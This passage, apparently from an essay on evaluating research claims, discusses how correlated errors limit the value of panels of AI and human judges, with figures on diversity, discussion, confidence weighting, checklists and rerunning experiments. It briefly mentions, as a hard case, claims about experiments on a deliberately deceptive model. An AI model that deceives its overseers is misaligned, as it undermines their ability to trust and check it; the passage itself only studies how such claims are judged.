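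Adding judges can help even less when the best one is already good. In *SLMJury* (2026), the top AI judges shared most of their mistakes, and the most accurate of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61 percent, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

Human experts may be less alike. Among researchers who predicted which of two methods would perform better, the correlation was about 0.2, estimated from only 45 pairs of methods. At that correlation, any number of researchers would be equivalent to at most five independent judges.

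*SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, a panel of any size is worth at most 1.9 independent judges if its members share a model family and 2.9 if they come from different families, so diversity adds about one judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. People with different training can share errors too. The economists and machine learning experts overestimated AI coding tools by almost the same amount.

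Diversity among judges may matter more when they talk to each other. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start with a true general belief about a scientific topic and others with a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it in panels. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven varied judges, while accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven copies of one model, a drop that could be due to chance.

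In the uniform panels, outvoted judges who had been told the true belief gave up the correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outvoted judges who had been told the false belief switched to the correct answer 8.6 percent of the time. In the varied panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The judges in the varied panels differed in assigned personality as well as in model, so the experiment can't show whether the models caused the change.

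Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online, without selecting for expertise, to judge claims about subjects such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. They report that voting produced the largest improvement, but they measured it from before the debate to after it. After the debate, individual judgments were right 61.3 percent of the time, majority votes 62.5 percent and votes weighted by confidence 65.3 percent. Voting itself therefore added little, and the extra gain from weighting could be due to chance.

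Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, but these were only about a quarter of all judgments. In the survey of language researchers, by contrast, the most confident respondents predicted their colleagues' opinions worst. Before relying on confidence, organizers would need to test whether it tracks accuracy on their kind of question.

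A checklist can help the same judges catch something they would all have missed, as it did when early-career reviewers used one to look for missing information in medical papers. In the 100-claim example, a checklist that reduced shared errors from 1 percent of questions to 0.2 percent would lower the chance of failure from 63 percent to 18 percent. But the early-career reviewers also raised more false alarms, and a checklist can't correct a false belief shared by the people who wrote it.

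Rerunning an experiment can settle a claim without relying on anyone's opinion of the original paper, though the rerun may contain its own mistakes. If experiments could settle 80 of the 100 claims, and judges' shared errors still affected 1 percent of the remaining 20, the chance of at least one wrong answer would fall to 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 percent.

But the remaining claims would probably be harder, such as those about how much an experiment on a deliberately deceptive model reveals about the next model. If all the shared errors were among those 20 claims, judges would be wrong on 5 percent of them. The chance of at least one wrong answer would then be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, about the same as before anyone reran an experiment.
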